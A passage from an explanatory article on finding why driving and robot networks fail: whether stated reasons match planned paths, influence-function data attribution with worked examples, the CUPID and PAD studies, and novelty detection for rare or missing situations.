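| Reason replaced with meaningless filler | 0.10 m | 0.03 m | 0.44 m |
| Reason deleted | under 0.01 m | 0.22 m | 0.67 m |
| Cameras blanked | 3.28 m | 3.24 m | 2.58 m |

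AutoVLA, a network from another team, reacted most when it had no meaningful text, and much less to the text's content. Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to meaning. Manalu and colleagues call even this link weak, because the largest effect is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is demanding, since a car without cameras has lost nearly all its information. Manalu and colleagues and Uber both found that changing the content of the reason changes what Alpamayo 1.5 does. The public version of Alpamayo-R1 responded less consistently, and according to Manalu and colleagues it lacks the reinforcement learning that its paper describes.

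They also checked whether each network's path matched its stated direction. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 66 of 74 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. The test may be unfair to Alpamayo, because many of its sideways decisions are brief movements around an obstacle. If the car moves left round a truck and is back in the middle of its lane six seconds later, the end of the path doesn't show that it went left.

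In another test, the researchers erased the object named in the model's stated reason and filled the space with realistic background. The model's new reasons no longer mentioned the object, but its new paths did not always match those reasons. Chembu and colleagues found a similar mismatch across 13 models. The models that answered questions about causes more accurately were not the ones that adjusted their paths more accurately when the scene changed.

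A stated reason is therefore a lead that engineers have to check. In one case from Uber, Alpamayo 1.5 tended to get stuck on an empty suburban road in CARLA, and its reasons mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. It failed to finish the route in all four trials, but finished every time when the team inserted a reason to accelerate, so the text was probably keeping the car from moving. NVIDIA's engineers could then search their labels for speed bumps on similar streets. They might find thousands, and they still wouldn't know from the stated reason which clips had caused the network to report one on this road.

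### Estimating what one example contributed

Data attribution begins by defining that contribution. Let f(θ) be a number that describes the behaviour, such as the planned speed at a stop line. Let θ̂ be the weights after training on all n examples, and θ̂₋z the weights after training without the example z. The influence of z is the change in behaviour caused by removing it:

influence(z) = f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂)

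Measuring exactly how each training example affects a network's behaviour requires retraining the network once per example. *TUCO* (2026), a paper on choosing simulated demonstrations for robots, notes how much computation this takes and uses the standard estimate, called an influence function, which requires only the existing network.

Training minimises the average error L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(zᵢ; θ). Suppose that z gets a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε · ℓ(z; θ) instead. At the new minimum θ_ε, the gradient, which is the list of slopes with respect to each weight, must be zero:

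∇L(θ_ε) + ε · ∇ℓ(z; θ_ε) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z; θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L. It measures how sharply the average error rises when the weights move away from their best values. By the chain rule, the behaviour changes at the rate

df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

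In normal training each example has the weight 1/n, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n:

influence(z) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

The last factor is the pull of z on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a movement of the weights, which is large where the other examples constrain them only weakly. The gradient of f converts that movement into a change in behaviour.

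The smallest possible model has one weight, θ, and simply crosses every stop line at θ km/h. Suppose that it trains on ten clips, nine of drivers who roll through at 8 km/h and one of a driver who stops. The error on a clip with speed y is ½(θ − y)². Training sets θ to the average speed, 7.2 km/h. The behaviour is θ itself, so its gradient is 1, and the second derivative of the error is also 1. The estimates are

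- for the full stop: (1/10) × 1 × 1 × (7.2 − 0) = +0.72 km/h
- for each rolling stop: (1/10) × 1 × 1 × (7.2 − 8) = −0.08 km/h

Retraining without the full-stop clip would give 8 km/h, so the clip's true influence is +0.8 km/h. The estimate is 10% too low because removing one clip in ten is not a tiny change. With 1,000 clips, the error would be 0.1%.

The calculation is harder for a real network, because with a billion weights the Hessian has a billion rows and a billion columns. Researchers therefore compress each gradient into a much shorter list by taking random combinations of its entries, and replace the Hessian with a small table calculated from these compressed gradients.

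### CUPID: which demonstrations make a robot arm fail

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) applied data attribution to robot arms, to find the demonstrations that made them fail. The work does not concern cars, but the arms also learned by behaviour cloning.

CUPID lets the trained policy attempt the task and records whether each trial succeeds (R = 1) or fails (R = −1), because the usual measure of behaviour, the error on recorded actions, poorly predicts whether a robot completes its task. For every action in a trial, the program estimates each demonstration's influence, which is how much it made that action more likely. A demonstration's score is the average, over all trials, of R times its summed influence on the actions in the trial. For example, a demonstration with a summed influence of 0.3 on a failed trial and 0.1 on a successful one scores (−0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = −0.1, and the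 program will tend to remove it.

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on three simulated tasks, with 300 demonstrations and 100 trials each, and on three tasks with a real arm, with 120 to 160 demonstrations and 25 trials each. In one real task, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the others picked it up and moved it. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After CUPID traced these failures to the sliding demonstrations and changed the mix of demonstrations, the new policies succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

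In another task, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls mostly appeared with a white background. The policy learned this shortcut and pulled horizontally whenever the background was white, even with another book on top. It succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%). CUPID gave low scores to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of white, and retraining without them raised the result to 21 of 25 (84%), an improvement unlikely to be due to chance. A rival method, which looked for differences between successful and failed trials, seemed to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

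In the simulated tasks, the demonstrations that people rated highest were not always the most useful for training. A method that selected for quality picked those demonstrations, but policies trained on CUPID's choices performed as well or better. The benefit of selecting data also depended on the task. In one, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance, while in another, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

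CUPID is hard to apply to cars for two reasons. Estimating the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy, which is tolerable for 300 demonstrations but not for millions of driving clips. The method also needs trials that end in success or failure. Researchers can let a robot arm drop a book 14 times in an afternoon, but the most important driving faults are rare, and nobody should repeat them on a road.

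### From robot arms to driving

Xu, Guo and colleagues applied the idea to driving in *PAD* (November 2026). They scored 208,413 simulated demonstrations that a developer might add to the real recordings used in NAVSIM, a test that replays recorded scenes. Instead of trials, they used a separate set of real scenes. They estimated how much each demonstration would reduce the network's error on each of these scenes, then added up the estimates, weighting each scene by how far the network's driving score there was above or below average.

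To check the scores, they sorted the demonstrations by score into five equal groups of about 42,000, removed one group at a time and retrained the DiffusionDrive planner. With all five groups, the planner scored 84.3 out of 100. Removing the lowest group raised this by 0.7 points, and removing the second-lowest raised it by 1.4. Removing any of the other three lowered it, by as much as 1.3 points for the highest group. The rank correlation between a group's score and the change in the planner's score after its removal was −0.90, so only one neighbouring pair of groups was out of the predicted order. This is good evidence about groups of 42,000, but it doesn't show that the score of a single demonstration can be trusted.

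The scores were also useful for choosing data.

| Training data for DiffusionDrive | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 84.8 |
| … plus all simulated demonstrations | 85.5 |
| … plus a random quarter of them | 85.7 |
| … plus the quarter with the highest PAD scores | 88.3 |

Adding all the simulated data improved driving on average but made it worse in 32.2% of scenes. Adding only the quarter that PAD selected made it worse in 11.6%, so choosing the data well also reduced the harm to driving that had been fine before.

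Xu and colleagues then scored the same demonstrations for three planners of different design. The rankings were barely correlated, with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.11. For any two planners, about 15% of the demonstrations in at least one top quarter were in both, compared with 14% expected by chance. The team concludes that the value of a demonstration depends on the network that learns from it. If so, a company that changes its network would have to search for harmful clips again.

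The low overlap could also mean that the individual scores are mostly noise, with just enough signal to show up in large groups. Researchers could test this by training the same planner twice from different random starting weights and comparing the two rankings. If those rankings also disagreed, the planner's design would not explain the low overlap. CUPID's results suggest that some of a demonstration's value doesn't depend on the network, because demonstrations chosen for a small policy also improved a much larger, general-purpose one. Agia and colleagues suggest that an unreliable strategy is bad for any robot that learns it.

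PAD's weighting makes it better suited to choosing data than to explaining a fault. It gives a negative weight to scenes in which the network drives badly, so a demonstration's score falls if it would bring the network closer to the human's path in such a scene. An engineer investigating one failure would want the score to rise instead, and could achieve this by leaving out the weights and using only the estimated effects on that scene.

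Xu and colleagues scored only simulated demonstrations and tested the results only in NAVSIM. Neither they nor Agia and colleagues traced a driving fault on a real road to the recordings that caused it.

### Shared credit and doubtful estimates

The stop-line model shows why such a trace would be difficult even with perfect arithmetic. The car rolls through because nine of the ten drivers did, but each of their clips has an influence of only −0.08 km/h, since removing one barely matters while the others remain. The nine estimates add up to −0.72 km/h, but removing all nine clips together would reduce the speed by 7.2 km/h, ten times as much. If an engineer sorted the clips by the size of their influence, the only clip of a full stop would come first.

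Driving data is full of such near-duplicates, because the same commuters pass the same junctions every day. CUPID and PAD both add up individual scores without accounting for how examples interact. Agia and colleagues warn that this can limit the benefit when the selected set is large. Scoring whole groups would help, but someone first has to decide which clips belong together. An engineer who already suspects rolling stops would think to group all the rolling stops at empty junctions, but that group is hard to find without the suspicion.

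The estimates become doubtful in large networks. According to *TUCO*, the formula requires smooth error functions and a Hessian with an inverse. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop earlier. A large network often has many combinations of weights that fit the data equally well, so the true Hessian may have no inverse. Adding a small constant to the table of gradients avoids this problem but changes the answer. The formula also describes a small step from the present weights, whereas retraining from scratch may produce quite different ones.

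PAD simplifies further by calculating influence only through the weights that produce the path and holding the earlier parts of the network fixed. The calculation would therefore omit a clip's effect in training those earlier parts to respond to a false cue, such as a distortion in the image.

Retraining to confirm an estimate is practical only for a few groups. Xu and colleagues retrained five times, plus once with all the data for comparison. Testing each of the 208,413 demonstrations separately would take 24 years if each retraining took an hour. Random differences between training runs would also hide small influences.

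### Looking for situations that are rare or missing

Data attribution methods can only score examples that are in the training set. If a car fails on a snowy bridge because the recordings contain no snowy bridges, the method will still rank the existing clips, and the highest-ranked ones may show dry bridges or snowy streets. An engineer might infer that snowy bridges are missing from the data, but might also conclude that those clips caused the failure and delete them.

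Older work looks for conditions that the training data covers thinly, without starting from a particular failure. *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to compress each camera image into 25 numbers and then rebuild the image from them. One of the numbers had to equal the steering. The network learned the others in training, and they came to reflect features such as the weather, the road surface and nearby vehicles, without anyone labelling these conditions beforehand.

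The program then counts how often each value of each number occurs in the training data. It keeps an image x for the next round of training with a probability proportional to

W(x) = Π 1 / (Qᵢ(x) + α)

Here Qᵢ(x) is the share of images with a similar value of number i, Π means the program multiplies the results for all the numbers, and α controls how strongly it favours rare images. Suppose only one number matters and it separates day from night, with 90% of the images taken during the day. With α = 0.1, a day image has a weight of 1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 1 and a night image has a weight of 1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 5. Night images then make up 0.1 × 5 / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 36% of the training, instead of 10%.

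The program counts each number separately, so it can overlook rare combinations. Suppose a tenth of 100,000 images show night and a tenth show sharp bends, but only three show a sharp bend at night. The formula gives each of those three the same weight as it would if there were 1,000 of them. Rarity is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. Xu and colleagues object that a difficult or unusual demonstration may be redundant or harmful, while an ordinary one may correct a serious fault.

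Amini and colleagues used the rebuilt images to find situations missing from the training data. A network usually rebuilds an unfamiliar kind of scene badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy, relative to the network's own uncertainty, suggests that the training data lacked such scenes. The program flagged over 97% of images from a time of day left out of training, and every camera malfunction in the data. Developers can use these results to decide what to record next. But the program detects only images that look new, so it may miss a school bus with its stop arm out if the training data showed only buses with the arm folded in, since the two may look very much alike.

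### Fixing a fault without tracing it

Developers can reply that, in practice, they rarely need to know which examples caused a fault. They can record more examples of the situation in which the car failed, retrain the network and repeat the test. Bojarski and colleagues think it is usually impossible to understand fully how a large network produces its output, and they accept this in exchange for high performance.

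Where recordings are missing, collecting them is the right remedy whether or not anyone can trace the fault. PilotNet's early faults support this. Adding rotated views to the training data stopped its small robot from drifting off the cycle path. This experiment on the data gave better evidence of the cause than an influence score could have, because no score would have identified the missing views.

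Adding new clips works less well when the existing recordings contain something harmful, because the new clips have to outweigh the old ones. The old clips stay in the data and may cause problems again when the mix changes. A successful retest also doesn't always show what caused the failure. After the retraining in Las Vegas, PilotNet may have learned to ignore the banners, or it may have learned where the new banners were. The car would have passed the retest either way, but if PilotNet had learned the banners' positions, the car would have failed again as soon as someone moved them.

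Developers who suspect a group of clips can test it without an attribution method by training networks with and without the group, ideally several of each. This takes a few training runs instead of one per clip, and it measures the group's combined effect, which scores for individual clips don't capture. Attribution could still save work by suggesting which groups to try first. Neither CUPID nor PAD tested whether it does this better than an experienced engineer with a saliency map and a search tool.
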